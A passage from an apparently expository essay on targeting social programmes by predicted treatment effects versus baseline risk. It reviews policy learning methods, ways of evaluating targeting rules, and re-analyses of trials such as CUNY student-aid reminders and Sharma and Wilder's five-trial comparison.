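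Kitagawa and Tetenov applied the method to an American trial of job training under the Job Training Partnership Act. According to *Orthogonal Policy Learning Under Ambiguity* (2021), they used data on 9,223 adult applicants and considered rules based on years of education and earnings in the previous year. The trial randomised eligibility for training, and not everyone who was eligible took part. Kitagawa and Tetenov therefore looked for the best way to assign eligibility, which is also what an agency usually controls.

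Athey and Wager (2017), in *Efficient Policy Learning*, published in 2021 as *Policy Learning with Observational Data*, extend the approach to records where nobody knows the treatment probabilities. They compute a doubly robust score for each person, then search for the rule with the largest value of

Σ (2π(Xᵢ) − 1) Γᵢ,

where π(Xᵢ) is 1 if the rule treats person i and 0 if it does not. A rule therefore earns the scores of the people it treats and loses the scores of those it leaves out. If the allowed rules are short decision trees, the result is a policy tree. It might say, for example, that people over 40 whose last job was in manufacturing go to counselling.

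Athey and Wager prove that the regret is at most of the order of √(VC/n), where n is the sample size and VC measures the complexity of the allowed rules, meaning how many different ways they can divide people up. Quadrupling the data or using a class of rules with a quarter of the complexity halves this bound. *Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026), a review of these methods, stresses that without a known lottery, they require conditions under which observational records reveal the effect, and first-stage models that are accurate enough.

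Short rules are also practical for a welfare agency, because caseworkers can check them and the agency can leave out characteristics it does not want to use. However, the best short tree may be much worse than a ranking by true effects, and the regret bound doesn't include that loss. Short trees don't remove the noise either. Suppose two rules each select a different 400 people from the records, with average scores of 0.14 and 0.06. The method chooses the first, but the difference of 0.08 has a standard error of about 0.07.

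### Effects as a function of baseline risk

What medical statisticians call risk modelling is a middle course between ranking people by risk and estimating effects from every characteristic. The analyst first predicts each person's baseline risk, then uses trial data to estimate how the effect changes with that risk. The agency then targets people at the risk level where the estimated gains are largest, which may be high, middle or low.

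Philipona, Mainetti and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating heterogeneous treatment effects from randomised trials*, use simulated trials to compare this with modelling the effect directly. In their version of risk modelling, the first stage is a logistic regression that gives each person a predicted log-odds of the bad outcome, h. The second stage is

log-odds of the outcome = α + βW + γh + δhW.

The most important coefficient is δ, which affects how the benefit varies with risk. If δ is zero and γ is one, the programme multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount, which produces the inverted U described in the previous section. With other values of δ, the benefit can keep rising with risk, as it does when a programme prevents a fixed share of failures. Trial data can help decide between these shapes.

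Direct effect modelling lets each characteristic change the treatment effect separately, so 20 characteristics require 20 coefficients for these changes instead of one. Philipona and colleagues used a penalty that shrinks unhelpful coefficients towards zero, and simulated trials of 500, 2,000 and 5,000 people with six characteristics. They ran 25 scenarios 1,000 times at each trial size, and generated most of the data from formulas that neither model could match exactly.

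The table gives the typical error in the predicted effect, in percentage points, for the basic scenarios. The first figure in each cell is for direct effect modelling and the second for risk modelling.

| What the characteristics do | 500 people | 2,000 people | 5,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| All predict risk, with a constant odds ratio | 8 / 5 | 4 / 3 | 3 / 2 |
| All predict risk and change the effect | 9 / 7 | 6 / 5 | 4 / 4 |
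| All predict risk, some also change the effect | 8 / 6 | 5 / 4 | 4 / 4 |
| One changes the effect without predicting risk | 9 / 9 | 5 / 7 | 3 / 7 |

Risk modelling was better in most scenarios with 500 or 2,000 people, and with 500 it was never worse. With 5,000, direct effect modelling was better in about half of the scenarios and risk modelling in about a quarter. Risk modelling's main weakness, shown in the last row, is that it can't represent a characteristic that changes the effect but not the baseline risk, so its error hardly falls as the trial grows.

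Philipona and colleagues consider such characteristics very rare in medicine. They may be more common in employment services, where the gain from training could depend on whether a local course suits a person's trade. The study also measured errors in the size of the effect without testing who would get a place, and it left out causal forests and the DR-learner. Still, it gives an agency with a small trial a good reason to start with risk modelling. It gives little reason for confidence in small trials, though, because with 500 people both methods were typically off by 5 to 10 points, which is as large as many programmes' average effect.

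### How many people a programme helps and harms

Even with unlimited data from a perfect trial, we could not tell exactly how many people a programme helped and how many it harmed. Suppose counselling raises employment from 50% to 60%. It might have helped 10 people in every 100 and harmed nobody, or helped 50 and harmed 40. The trial results would be the same in both cases.

| Per 100 people | If it harms nobody | If it harms as many as possible |
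|---|---|---|
| In work with or without counselling | 50 | 10 |
| In work only with counselling | 10 | 50 |
| In work only without counselling | 0 | 40 |
| Out of work with or without counselling | 40 | 0 |

Both columns have 60 people in work with counselling and 50 without. Only 40% are out of work with counselling, so the share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 40%. The share helped is always 10 points higher, between 10% and 50%. An office that assumes counselling never harms anyone can conclude that counselling helped exactly 10%, but the trial provides no evidence for that assumption.

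Kallus (2022) proves in *What's the Harm?* that recorded characteristics can narrow the possible range for the share of people harmed. For each kind of person, this share is at least the size of the average effect if that effect is negative, and at least zero otherwise. It is at most the share in work without the programme or the share out of work with it, whichever is smaller. Averaging these limits over all kinds of people gives the narrowest range the data support.

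Suppose the group is made up of two halves. Counselling raises employment from 20% to 50% in one half and lowers it from 80% to 70% in the other. The overall figures are still 50% and 60%, but the share harmed must now be between 5% and 25%, and the share helped between 15% and 35%. Effect-based targeting would leave out the second half and so avoid the fall in employment there. It could still harm up to a fifth of the first half.

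Kallus applied the method to a French trial that offered jobseekers standard services, counselling from the public service or counselling from private firms, and recorded who found work within six months. Replacing private with public counselling had a slightly positive average effect. The data were consistent with this change harming nobody until Kallus took jobseekers' characteristics into account. The lower bound on the share harmed then rose above zero, even after allowing for sampling error, so the change must have harmed some people. The same was true of moving people from standard services to either kind of counselling. Nobody can tell from the data which people were harmed, but Kallus suggests looking first at the kinds of people whose estimated average effect is zero or negative.

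## Testing a targeting rule when no one's gain is observed

No trial can show which jobseekers a programme helped, but an agency can still test whether its ranking puts the people who would gain most first. It can compare average outcomes between groups, which are comparable if places in the programme are assigned by lottery.

### What predictive accuracy measures

Developers often summarise the accuracy of a risk score by its AUC ("area under the curve"). In an employment office, this is the chance that a randomly chosen person who stayed unemployed had a higher risk score than a randomly chosen person who found work. The AUC is 0.5 for a score that does no better than chance and 1 for a perfect score.

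In the example with four kinds of jobseeker, ranking people by their true risk predicts unemployment fairly well, with an AUC of 0.80. But when there are 100 places to fill, this ranking adds fewer jobs than a lottery. Ranking people by their true effects adds ten times as many jobs as ranking them by risk, even though it predicts unemployment only slightly better than chance, with an AUC of 0.55.

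The AUC depends only on who finds work without counselling, so it stays the same whatever effect counselling has. If people with serious health problems gained most from counselling, the risk score would be the best possible rule for allocating 100 places, and its AUC would still be 0.80.

Liu and colleagues report that some systems fail to improve outcomes even though their models predict accurately on the data used to build them. Finding out whether a system helps therefore requires measuring outcomes. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study of a dropout warning system in Wisconsin schools, which suggested that the system had little or no effect, and a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points.

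### Comparing people with similar predicted effects

The simplest test of a predicted effect uses a randomised trial. The agency builds its model on some participants and holds out the rest. It then predicts an effect for each held-out person and sorts them into bands, such as fifths, by predicted effect. Because the trial assigned counselling at random, the difference in employment between counselled and uncounselled people in each band estimates that band's average effect. If the ranking works, the difference should be larger in the bands with higher predicted effects.

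Davis and Heller (2017), in *Using Causal Forests to Predict Treatment Heterogeneity*, ran this kind of test on two trials of a summer jobs programme for young people. *Personalizing Marketplace Policies with Competing Objectives and Constrained Experiments* (2026) did the same with an experiment on an online job marketplace. Predicted and observed effects on the outcome the company wanted to improve had a correlation of 0.95 across ten bands of held-out job postings. That is encouraging, but averaging within bands removes much of the noise, and the correlation doesn't show whether the predictions were the right size, since doubling them all would leave it unchanged.

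An agency can test a risk score in the same way, by sorting held-out people into risk bands and estimating the programme's effect in each. This shows whether the people at highest risk gain most, without requiring a model of effects.

Testing the rule on held-out records does not remove the bias from unrecorded reasons for treatment. In the earlier example, where caseworkers favoured motivated workers, the estimated effect would be inflated in the held-out records too, so the test would seem to confirm it.

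### Why the best-looking group is overestimated

A model overfits when it learns chance patterns in its training data that will not recur in new data. Suppose an office estimates the effect of counselling for 20 kinds of jobseeker. The true effect is 5 percentage points for all of them, and each estimate has a standard error of 7 points. The largest of the 20 estimates will be about 18 points on average. If the office gives its places to that group, it will expect 18 extra jobs per 100 places and get 5. Estimating the effect again with new people of the same kind removes this bias. Honest splitting has the same purpose.

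Chernozhukov, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *Generic Machine Learning Inference on Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in Randomized Experiments*, show that a good prediction method can easily predict differences in treatment effects that don't exist. They simulated 1,000 people and a treatment that did nothing, then trained a random forest on half of the people. The forest still predicted different effects for different people. When they tested the predictions on the other half, they found no significant evidence that the treatment had any effect or that its effects differed.

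The same problem affects trials that report effects for subgroups, as 76 of the 189 economics trials they reviewed did. One remedy is to name a few groups before seeing the results, which makes splitting the sample unnecessary. An analyst who instead searches the data for groups has to split the sample. In one of their numerical examples, splitting reduced the power to detect differences about as much as halving the sample would. They also say that in many applications they know of, effects seemed to differ between groups but a disciplined test found no systematic difference. Either the differences were flukes or the samples were too small to confirm them.

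A held-out sample gives a fair test only if the agency doesn't use it to choose the rule. An agency that tries 20 rules on the same held-out people and keeps the best one will overestimate how well that rule works, for the same reason as before.

The result also depends on which people are held out. Chernozhukov and colleagues therefore repeat the split 250 times in their application and report the median estimate, which makes it less likely that two researchers with the same data will reach different conclusions. Imai and Li (2025), in a comment published with the article, object that repeated splitting takes too much computing when the models are complex, and propose a method based on the trial's own randomisation instead.

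### Uplift curves and the rank-weighted average treatment effect

Bands show how effects vary along a ranking, but an agency may want one number for comparing rankings. Yadlowsky, Shah and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Treatment Prioritization Rules via Rank-Weighted Average Treatment Effects*, begin with the gain from treating only the top share u of people:

TOC(u) = average effect among the top share u − average effect among everyone.

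TOC stands for "targeting operator characteristic". At u = 0.2 it is the advantage, per place, of giving places to the top fifth rather than holding a lottery. At u = 1 it is always zero, because everyone gets a place. The rank-weighted average treatment effect, or RATE, adds up these advantages over every possible number of places:

RATE = ∫₀¹ α(u) TOC(u) du,

where the analyst chooses the weights α(u). Setting α(u) = 1 gives the area under the TOC curve, or AUTOC, which puts most weight on the people at the very top of the ranking. Setting α(u) = u gives the Qini coefficient, which comes from uplift modelling. Marketing analysts plot the total gain against the share of people treated, in what they call an uplift or Qini curve. The coefficient is the area between this curve and the straight line that a lottery would produce.

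In the example with four kinds of jobseeker, the average effect is 7.4 points. The table gives the measures for both rankings, in percentage points.

| | Ranked by effect | Ranked by risk |
|---|---|---|
| Average effect in the top fifth | 20 | 2 |
| TOC at one fifth | 12.6 | −5.4 |
| AUTOC | 5.9 | 0.1 |
| Qini coefficient | 1.7 | 0.6 |

With 100 places, the risk ranking does worse than a lottery, but its Qini coefficient is still positive. This is because the coefficient also counts the ranking's better results with 200 places, when it reaches the workers from the shrinking trade as well. An office that knows how many places it has should look at the TOC for that number before any summary of the whole curve.

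To estimate these quantities, the analyst gives each held-out person a doubly robust score, sorts people by the ranking under test, and averages the scores of those at the top. Recomputing the RATE on many random halves of the data gives its standard error. The method does not depend on how the agency produced the ranking, so it can compare a risk score, an estimated CATE and a caseworker's list on the same scale. A RATE near zero may mean that effects do not differ between people, or that they differ in ways unrelated to the ranking.

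Yadlowsky and colleagues compared the two sets of weights in simulated trials of 400 people, repeated 10,000 times. The Qini coefficient was better at detecting a useful ranking when effects varied across most of the population, and the AUTOC was better when only about a tenth of people responded. Published Qini coefficients use different scales. The coefficient from the job marketplace experiment is 0.80 on a scale where 1 means a perfect ranking, so it can't be compared with the 1.7 points in the table.

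### Whether the predicted differences are the right size

A ranking can be correct even if the predicted effects are far too large. Chernozhukov and colleagues test their size by finding the straight line that best predicts the true effect from the model's prediction, τ̂(x):

τ(x) ≈ β₁ + β₂ × (τ̂(x) − average prediction).

Here β₁ is the average effect, and β₂ is the covariance between true and predicted effects divided by the variance of the predictions. If β₂ is 1, the predicted differences are the right size on average. If it is 0.5, people with a predicted effect 10 points above average gain about 5 points more than average. If it is 0, either effects do not differ between people or the predictions do not capture the differences.

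Nobody observes τ(x), but a regression on held-out trial data can estimate both numbers. In a trial that treats half the participants, the analyst codes treatment as +0.5 for treated people and −0.5 for the rest, then regresses the outcome on this variable and its product with the centred prediction. The coefficient on the product estimates β₂. Adding a prediction of each person's baseline outcome makes the estimate more precise.

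Their sorted-group test estimates the average effect within bands of τ̂(x), with the same adjustment for baseline outcomes, and checks whether the top and bottom bands differ. They applied both tests to a package of incentives, reminders and local ambassadors for child immunisation in India. Estimates of β₂ were close to 1. In their main model, the package increased measles vaccinations by about 13 a month in the fifth of villages with the largest predicted effects and reduced them by 8 in the fifth with the smallest. Their test gives strong evidence that effects differed, but only 25 villages got the package and each split held out a third of the sample, so the estimated sizes of the effects depend on very few treated villages.

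Failing a test is weaker evidence against a targeting rule than passing is in its favour. *Statistical Inference for Heterogeneous Treatment Effects Discovered by Generic Machine Learning* (2022) warns that machine learning methods can miss real differences in treatment effects when there are many characteristics and few people, as is usual for a welfare agency with one trial.

### How many people a test needs

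Suppose an office has 1,000 held-out people from a trial that counselled half of them. The top fifth by predicted effect contains 100 counselled people, of whom 60% find work, and 100 uncounselled people, of whom 48% do. The estimated effect is 12 points, with a standard error of

√(0.60 × 0.40 / 100 + 0.48 × 0.52 / 100) = 0.07,

or 7 points. The 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 26 points, so counselling might do nothing for this group or might be remarkably effective. Cutting the standard error to 2 points takes (7/2)², or about 12, times as many people. The office would need some 12,000 held-out people, and if it held out a third of its sample, a trial of about 36,000.

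Showing that the top fifth gains more than everyone else is harder still, since with 1,000 people the difference between the two effects has a standard error of nearly 8 points. Comparing two rules is also hard, because only the people chosen by one rule and not the other provide information. If a risk rule and an effect rule each choose 200 people and agree on 100 of them, the difference in their average effects has a standard error of about 7 points, so an effect rule that truly added 7 more jobs per 100 places would be only about one standard error ahead.

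Tests that use the whole ranking, such as the RATE or β₂, can detect with fewer people that a ranking contains some information, but they don't precisely estimate how many jobs the office's 200 places would add. Chernozhukov and colleagues advise researchers who want to exploit differences in effects to plan for larger samples than they would need to test the average effect, and think these samples are still feasible in the field. They seem feasible for a national employment service, but few local offices could recruit enough people alone.

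### The value of a whole rule

An agency can also estimate the average outcome if it followed a rule for everyone. With π(x) = 1 for people the rule treats and 0 for the rest, this is

V(π) = E[π(X)Y(1) + (1 − π(X))Y(0)].

A trial can estimate this average because its lottery gives some people what the rule would have given them. If the trial treats half the participants, the average outcome of these people estimates V(π). If it treats a different share, the analyst weights each of them by one over the probability of the treatment they got.

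*Producing Policy Recommendations* applies this to a trial in Amravati, India, that gave a random third of 1,345 small-business owners a grant of 6,000 rupees, about $100. Before the grants, the owners had ranked others in their neighbourhood group on their business prospects. The analysis used 60% of the data to choose a rule based on age and this community ranking, and the rest to test it. The rule gives grants to owners older than 29.5 who rank above the 71st percentile, who make up about a quarter of the test group.

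| Comparison | Difference in average profits (rupees) | Standard error | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting against no grants | 1,021 | 473 | 91 to 1,951 |
| Targeting against grants for everyone | −271 | 493 | −1,240 to 697 |
| Grants for everyone against no grants | 1,292 | 683 | −49 to 2,634 |

Targeting beat giving no grants (p = 0.03) and was not distinguishable from giving everyone a grant (p = 0.58). The paper concludes that targeting keeps most of the gain from universal grants at a much lower cost. The point estimates support this, since targeting achieves 79% of the gain for a quarter of the money. But the interval includes a loss of 1,240 rupees per owner compared with universal grants, which is nearly all of their estimated benefit. Only about 44 people in the test group both met the rule's conditions and got a grant.

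These comparisons also leave out a lottery for the same number of grants, which is the alternative that matters most to an agency with a fixed budget. Giving grants to a random quarter of owners would raise average profits by about 323 rupees, a quarter of the universal gain. The rule would raise them by about 698 rupees more than that. The published standard errors imply a standard error of about 376 rupees for this difference, which gives a p-value of roughly 0.06. This is suggestive evidence that the rule picks the right people, but it is weaker than the comparison with no grants makes it look.

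The analysis also used a single split of the data. *Better Measurement or Larger Samples?* (2026), which tests similar rules, repeats the split 2,000 times. Every targeting rule it considered did better than choosing at random. Rules that added community rankings to recorded characteristics did worse than the status quo in a third fewer splits than rules that used recorded characteristics alone. However, all 2,000 splits come from one sample, so if that sample was unusual, every split will reflect that.

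When most people benefit and the budget doesn't limit how many can be treated, targeting may do little better than treating everyone. *Structured Payment in Pawnshop Borrowing* (2026) estimates that its best targeting model assigned the right loan contract only 1.9 percentage points more often than a rule requiring structured payments from all borrowers.

### Whether a rule holds in another place or year

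Testing a rule on randomly held-out people can't show how well it would work in other places or years, because those people come from the same place and year as the people used to build it. A harder test is to build the rule on data from some towns or years and try it on others.

If only the mix of people changes, the original trial may be enough to compare the rules again. An office with twice the trial's share of first-time jobseekers can double their weight in the trial data, as long as the trial included enough of them and counselling has the same effect on people with the same characteristics.

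That last condition can easily fail. Suppose counselling multiplies everyone's odds of finding work by 1.65. In a good year, one group has a 45% chance of finding work without it and gains 12 points, while another has a 75% chance and gains 8. A severe recession then cuts those chances to 18% and 45%. The first group now gains 9 points and the second gains 12, so the order of effects has reversed, although the programme and the order of risk have not changed. An office that has modelled the effect as a function of baseline risk can get the new order right by updating the risks from recent records, provided that the multiplier stays the same.

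*Producing Policy Recommendations* describes a more reassuring result by Adjaho and Christensen (2025). They allow outcomes in the new place to differ from those in the trial by enough to shift the average effect by up to ε, and judge each rule by its worst case. If the mix of people stays the same and outcomes have no lower limit, every rule loses exactly ε in its worst case, so the rule that did best in the trial also has the best worst case. It may still not be the best rule in practice, as the recession example shows. Kido (2022) makes different assumptions about how outcomes may change, and under those assumptions the choice of rule can change.

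The programme may also change when another agency runs it. An office can learn little about whom to send to a short video course from a trial of counselling by experienced staff, even if both programmes have the same name and serve similar jobseekers. *Producing Policy Recommendations* therefore limits its findings to the intervention and population in the study.

Risk scores can also fail in new settings, but their failures are easier to see. Liu and colleagues cite an external evaluation of a widely used hospital score for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The score missed 67% of patients with sepsis while raising alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. The evaluators could find this by comparing alerts with diagnoses. An office that borrows an effect rule from another city cannot check the rule this way against its own records. Chernozhukov and colleagues found villages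 where the immunisation package appeared to backfire, and they recommend piloting such programmes in the relevant setting before expanding them.

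## Trials re-analysed to compare the two rules

An agency can compare risk-based and effect-based targeting without running a new trial. It can build both scores from the records of a finished randomised trial and estimate what each rule would have achieved with a limited number of places. Researchers have done this with trials of student-aid reminders, job training, small school classes, blood-pressure treatment and, in Kenya, cash transfers.

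### How the comparison works

The analyst holds out some of the participants and uses the rest to fit both models, with the risk model fitted only to untreated people and the effect model to treated and untreated people. The analyst then selects the same number of held-out people under each rule and averages their doubly robust scores to estimate how much the programme helps each selected group.

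Both rules choose from the same people, for the same programme and the same number of places. Any difference between the average effects in the two groups they choose is therefore due to the rules or to chance. Chance matters a lot because most trials recruited only enough people to measure one average effect. The trial must also have included the kinds of people the agency chooses between. A trial that admitted only people at high risk can't show whether people at low risk would have gained more.

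### Earlier comparisons in marketing and medicine

Companies trying to keep customers often send offers to those most likely to leave. Ascarza (2018), in *Retention Futility*, used data from two field experiments to compare this practice with choosing the customers whose decisions an offer was most likely to change. In one experiment, a North American membership organisation added a gift to some of its renewal notices. In the other, a mobile-phone company in the Middle East texted some customers an offer of extra credit if they topped up. According to the American Marketing Association's *Eva Ascarza Receives 2023 Weitz-Winer-O’Dell Award for “Retention Futility”*, targeting by predicted response instead of risk reduced the share of customers leaving by 4.1 to 8.7 percentage points. In some cases, targeting the customers most likely to leave made more of them leave. Later work has mostly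 changed the outcome that companies target. Aurélie Lemmens of the Rotterdam School of Management argues for targeting the extra profit from each customer, since some customers are worth more than others. Huang and Ascarza (2024), in *Doing more with less*, use short-term signals to target long-term effects.

Doctors also tend to treat the patients at highest risk first. Inoue, Athey and Tsugawa (2023), in the *International Journal of Epidemiology*, re-analysed two trials that randomly assigned 10,672 people to a systolic blood pressure target of below 120 or below 140 mmHg. They used a causal forest to estimate how much each person would gain from the stricter target. *The High-benefit Approach* (Inoue, 2025) reports that the stricter target reduced cardiovascular risk by an average of 9.36 percentage points among people with a positive estimated benefit, but by only 1.65 points among people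 whose blood pressure was 130 or higher. The two cut-offs may select different numbers of people, so this comparison does not show which rule is better when places are limited. The 9.36-point reduction also looks very large, because one of the trials found that stricter control reduced cardiovascular risk by a quarter, and if that were true for everyone, only people with a risk of about 37% would gain so much. Inoue and co-authors later studied a trial of Medicaid in Oregon and found that coverage lowered blood pressure among people who had previously spent little or nothing on health care, while depression fell most among older people with extensive health problems. Who gains most from a programme can therefore depend on the outcome an agency chooses.

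### Reminders to renew student aid

In a 2025 study in the *Journal of Econometrics*, Athey and colleagues used trials at the City University of New York's community colleges to compare the two rules, giving each the same number of places. American students have to renew their application for federal financial aid every year. The university and ideas42, a behavioural design organisation, ran the trials in 2017 and 2018 with students who had not renewed by February. All of them got their college's usual emails, and a randomly chosen group also got extra emails and text messages encouraging them to file by the priority deadline of 30 June. One text said that many people finish the form in 30 minutes or less, and others gave the opening hours of an office that would help.

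| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 25,167 | 40,638 |
| Colleges | 3 | 5 |
| Share sent reminders | 50% | 86% |
| Filed on time without reminders | 37% | 38% |
| Filed on time with reminders | 43% | 50% |
| Average effect (percentage points) | 6.4 | 12.1 |

Athey and colleagues compared targeting rules using the 2017 students, because that year's trial left many more students without reminders. The next table shows what each rule would achieve if the university could remind only half the students. The total gain is the increase in on-time filing from reminding everyone, 6.9 points after adjusting for students' characteristics.

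| Who gets the reminders | Share of the total gain | Extra on-time renewals per 1,000 students reminded |
|---|---|---|
| The half least likely to file | about 29% | 40 |
| A random half | 50% | 69 |
| The half with the largest effects according to a causal forest | 68% | 93 |
| The half most likely to file | about 71% | 97 |
| The half with the largest effects according to a simple model | 75% | 103 |

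The last column is calculated from the shares and the total gain. The figure for the half most likely to file is the total gain minus the other half's gain.

Risk-based targeting here means reminding the students least likely to file. It did much worse than a lottery, whether the number of reminders was large or small, even though these students have the most room to improve. The best approach was to start with students who had a moderate chance of filing and leave those with the lowest chance until last.

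Athey and colleagues suggest that a reminder is a weak push, so it mainly affects students who are already close to filing. Students who had dropped out by the time the reminders went out responded less than those still enrolled. This pattern also fits the inverted U that arises when a programme multiplies everyone's odds by the same amount. The average chance of filing was 37%, so many students would be below the peak, in the range where the effect grows with the chance of filing.

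A university might still care more about the students least likely to file. If it could remind only the less likely half or the more likely half, it would choose the less likely half only if it valued an extra renewal there at least about 2.4 times as much as one in the other half. Athey and colleagues note that an agency can build such weights into the targeting rule. It can also use the results to identify students whom reminders don't help much, and design something else for them.

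### Why a simple model beat the causal forest

The simple model first uses a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict each student's chance of filing without a reminder. A logistic regression then relates filing to this prediction and to whether the student got a reminder. It assumes that the reminder multiplies every student's odds of filing by the same amount, so it estimates only three numbers. The causal forest has to estimate which combinations of age, grades, credits and other characteristics go with larger effects, and the evidence on effects is much noisier than the evidence on filing.

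The causal forest found real differences in treatment effects. Its estimates for 2017 ranged from about 0 to 15 points, and the slope that tests whether predicted differences are the right size was 0.76, with a standard error of 0.23. The slope is clearly above zero but below one, so the forest may have exaggerated the differences. The forest also did not reliably rank students with large predicted effects. When Athey and colleagues used only information from before the spring semester, students in the quarter with the largest predicted effects gained 1.4 points less than those in the next quarter, with a standard error of 1.7.

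The simple model's lead over the forest is less certain than the failure of risk-based targeting. The 95% confidence intervals for their shares of the total gain overlap, running from 67% to 84% for the simple model and from 60% to 77% for the forest. Still, none of the more complicated models did clearly better than the simple one. These included a hybrid that used both the predicted chance of filing and the forest's estimates.

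Athey and colleagues also ran simulations in which they varied how much effects differed between students. The simple model did best when the differences were as large as the forest had estimated or half as large, and the forest did best when they were three times as large. The hybrid came close to the better of the two each time, which makes it attractive to an agency that doesn't know how much effects vary. Halving the number of students increased the simple model's advantage.

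This result is surprising because in simulations by Philipona and colleagues, models based on baseline risk did best in small trials but lost much of their advantage by 5,000 people, and the New York trial had 25,000. The likely explanation is that effects varied only moderately between students, so even a trial of that size was too small for the forest to measure the differences well.

The simple model would not suit every programme. In an example from Philipona and colleagues, a treatment halves everyone's risk of a bad outcome, so the people at highest risk gain most. An agency that copied the New York model for such a treatment would turn many of them away. Athey and colleagues tried a more flexible model that estimated from the data how the effect changes with the chance of filing, and it did about as well as the simple model or slightly worse.

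Athey and colleagues compared the rules using one year of data from three colleges. The 2018 data also provide some evidence, though weaker, that the causal forest's ranking was better than a lottery. The p-value was 0.02 with information from just before the reminders went out, and 0.08 with only earlier information. They acknowledge that targeting is not very valuable for this programme. Reminders are cheap and showed no sign of discouraging anyone, so the university could send them to everyone. I take the study mainly as a warning to agencies whose programme places are expensive, because the same mistake could cost them much more.

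### Five trials from different fields

Risk-based targeting might do better with other programmes. Sharma and Wilder re-analysed five trials, and measured risk by predicting each person's outcome without treatment.

| Trial | Treatment | Outcome | People analysed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor families in India | Large one-off grant | Family spending | 796 |
| National Supported Work, United States | Job training | Income in 1978 | 722 |
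| Project STAR, Tennessee | Class of 13–17 pupils instead of 22–25 | Kindergarten test scores | 3,712 |
| Chronic headache | Acupuncture | Headache severity after a year | 401 |
| Chest surgery | Liquorice gargle before the operation | Throat pain after four hours | 236 |

People at higher risk seemed to gain more on average in every trial except the job-training one, where the estimated effect hardly changed with risk. But the estimates were imprecise in all five trials and gave very little statistically significant evidence that people at high risk gained more. Effects also seemed to vary a lot between people at the same level of risk, although much of that variation is probably noise in the individual scores.

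Sharma and Wilder then used half of each trial to build the targeting rules and the other half to test them. Risk-based targeting tended to do better than a lottery, but the confidence intervals overlapped in every trial. Effect-based targeting clearly beat risk-based targeting only in the Tennessee class-size trial. It also looked better in the job-training trial, but the difference could easily have been due to chance. The two rules were indistinguishable in the other three trials.

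Tennessee was also the largest trial, with nearly five times as many people as the next. This is consistent with a lack of data being the main obstacle to effect-based targeting. In the earlier example with twenty kinds of jobseeker, ranking by estimated effect beat ranking by risk only once the trial had about 2,300 people. The job-training trial had only about 360 people for building the rules and the same number for testing them. With so few people, finding no difference between the rules is weak evidence about which is better.

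These results are compatible with those from New York, because reminders seem to help students who are already close to filing, whereas a large grant may well do more for poorer families. An agency therefore can't assume that risk-based targeting is harmful because it failed in one trial, or safe because the relationship sloped upwards in four others.

Sharma and Wilder also tested what would happen if the agency had only biased records. They simulated this by deleting some of the treated people who seemed to have gained most and some of the untreated people who seemed to have the least to gain. In the Tennessee trial, the advantage of effect-based targeting shrank as they deleted more people, until the two rules did about equally well. The deletions made little difference in the trials where the effect estimates had been no better than the risk score. This is only weak evidence that biased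 records do little harm, because effect-based targeting had no advantage to lose in those trials.

### A simulation that ranks people by their own outcomes

To find out what effect-based targeting could achieve with better estimates, Sharma and Wilder repeated the comparison, ranking people directly by their doubly robust scores instead of by effects predicted from their characteristics. With nobody deleted from the data, effect-based targeting did significantly better than risk-based targeting in all five trials. It usually still did better after they deleted a large share of the data. They conclude that the potential gains are substantial, and that agencies should be willing to accept some bias in exchange for data that predict outcomes well.

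This simulation does not support that conclusion. A person's doubly robust score contains their actual outcome, and Sharma and Wilder used it both to rank people and to judge the ranking. They acknowledge that no agency could rank people this way, but treat it as imitating a very accurate model. It is much more favourable to the rule than such a model would be, because the ranking also uses chance variation in each person's outcome that no model could predict.

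Suppose a counselling programme has no effect. Everyone has a 50% chance of finding work, and a trial counsels half of them. If the predictions are correct, the scores are as follows.

| | Found work | Did not find work |
|---|---|---|
| Counselled | 1 | −1 |
| Not counselled | −1 | 1 |

About a quarter of the participants fall into each cell. Ranking people by these scores puts counselled people who found work and uncounselled people who didn't at the top. Their average score is 1, so the analyst would conclude that counselling raises their employment by 100 percentage points, although it has no effect on any of them.

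The problem remains when effects are real. In the earlier example, effects averaged 5 points with a standard deviation of 4, so choosing a fifth of people with perfect knowledge of who gains most would produce an average gain of 10.6 points among them. If about half of people find work, ranking them by their own scores would produce an apparent gain of around 100 points. A model could not achieve that gain with any amount of extra data, because it can only use what is known about people before the programme starts.

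The same flaw probably explains much of the apparent resistance to bias. Deleting people distorts the models used to calculate the scores, but each remaining person's actual outcome still affects both their rank and the measure of success. The simulation therefore can't show how much bias an agency could tolerate in its records.

A fairer test would simulate people with known treatment effects, draw their outcomes at random, estimate the effects from those outcomes, and judge the resulting ranking by the true effects. Athey and colleagues did this in their simulations for the student-aid trial. Sharma and Wilder's main claim, that accurate estimates of effects would raise the total gain, follows from the algebra and doesn't need a simulation. It is still unclear how accurate the estimates can become, but Sharma and Wilder's results with real predictions suggest that trials of a few hundred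 people are usually too small to estimate effects accurately.

### How much extra weight the worst-off would need

An agency that cares more about people at high risk might prefer risk-based targeting even if it produces a smaller total gain. Sharma and Wilder estimate how much more it would have to care. They give each person a welfare weight proportional to

e^(α × r),

where r is the person's position in the risk ranking, from 0 for the lowest risk to 1 for the highest. If α is zero, everyone counts equally. A larger α gives more weight to people at high risk. Someone three quarters of the way up the ranking counts e^(α/2) times as much as someone a quarter of the way up, so α = 3 means that a gain to the first person is worth about 4.5 times the same gain to the second.

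For each trial, they looked for the smallest α at which risk-based targeting did better, up to a ratio of about 100. The table gives their results with real predictions as that ratio. A ratio of 1 means that risk-based targeting did better without any extra weight.

| Trial | 5% of data deleted | 20% deleted | 30% deleted | 40% deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very poor families in India | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
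| Job training | none found | none found | 1 | none found |
| Class size | 12 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 2.1 |
| Acupuncture | 6 | 90 | 33 | 6 |
| Liquorice gargle | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Sharma and Wilder conclude that where effect-based targeting works at all, only fairly extreme weights on high-risk people would justify targeting by risk instead. The class-size trial partly supports this. With little bias in the data, a pupil at the 75th percentile of risk would have to count 12 times as much as one at the 25th. With the most biased data, a ratio of about 2 would be enough, which many people would consider reasonable.

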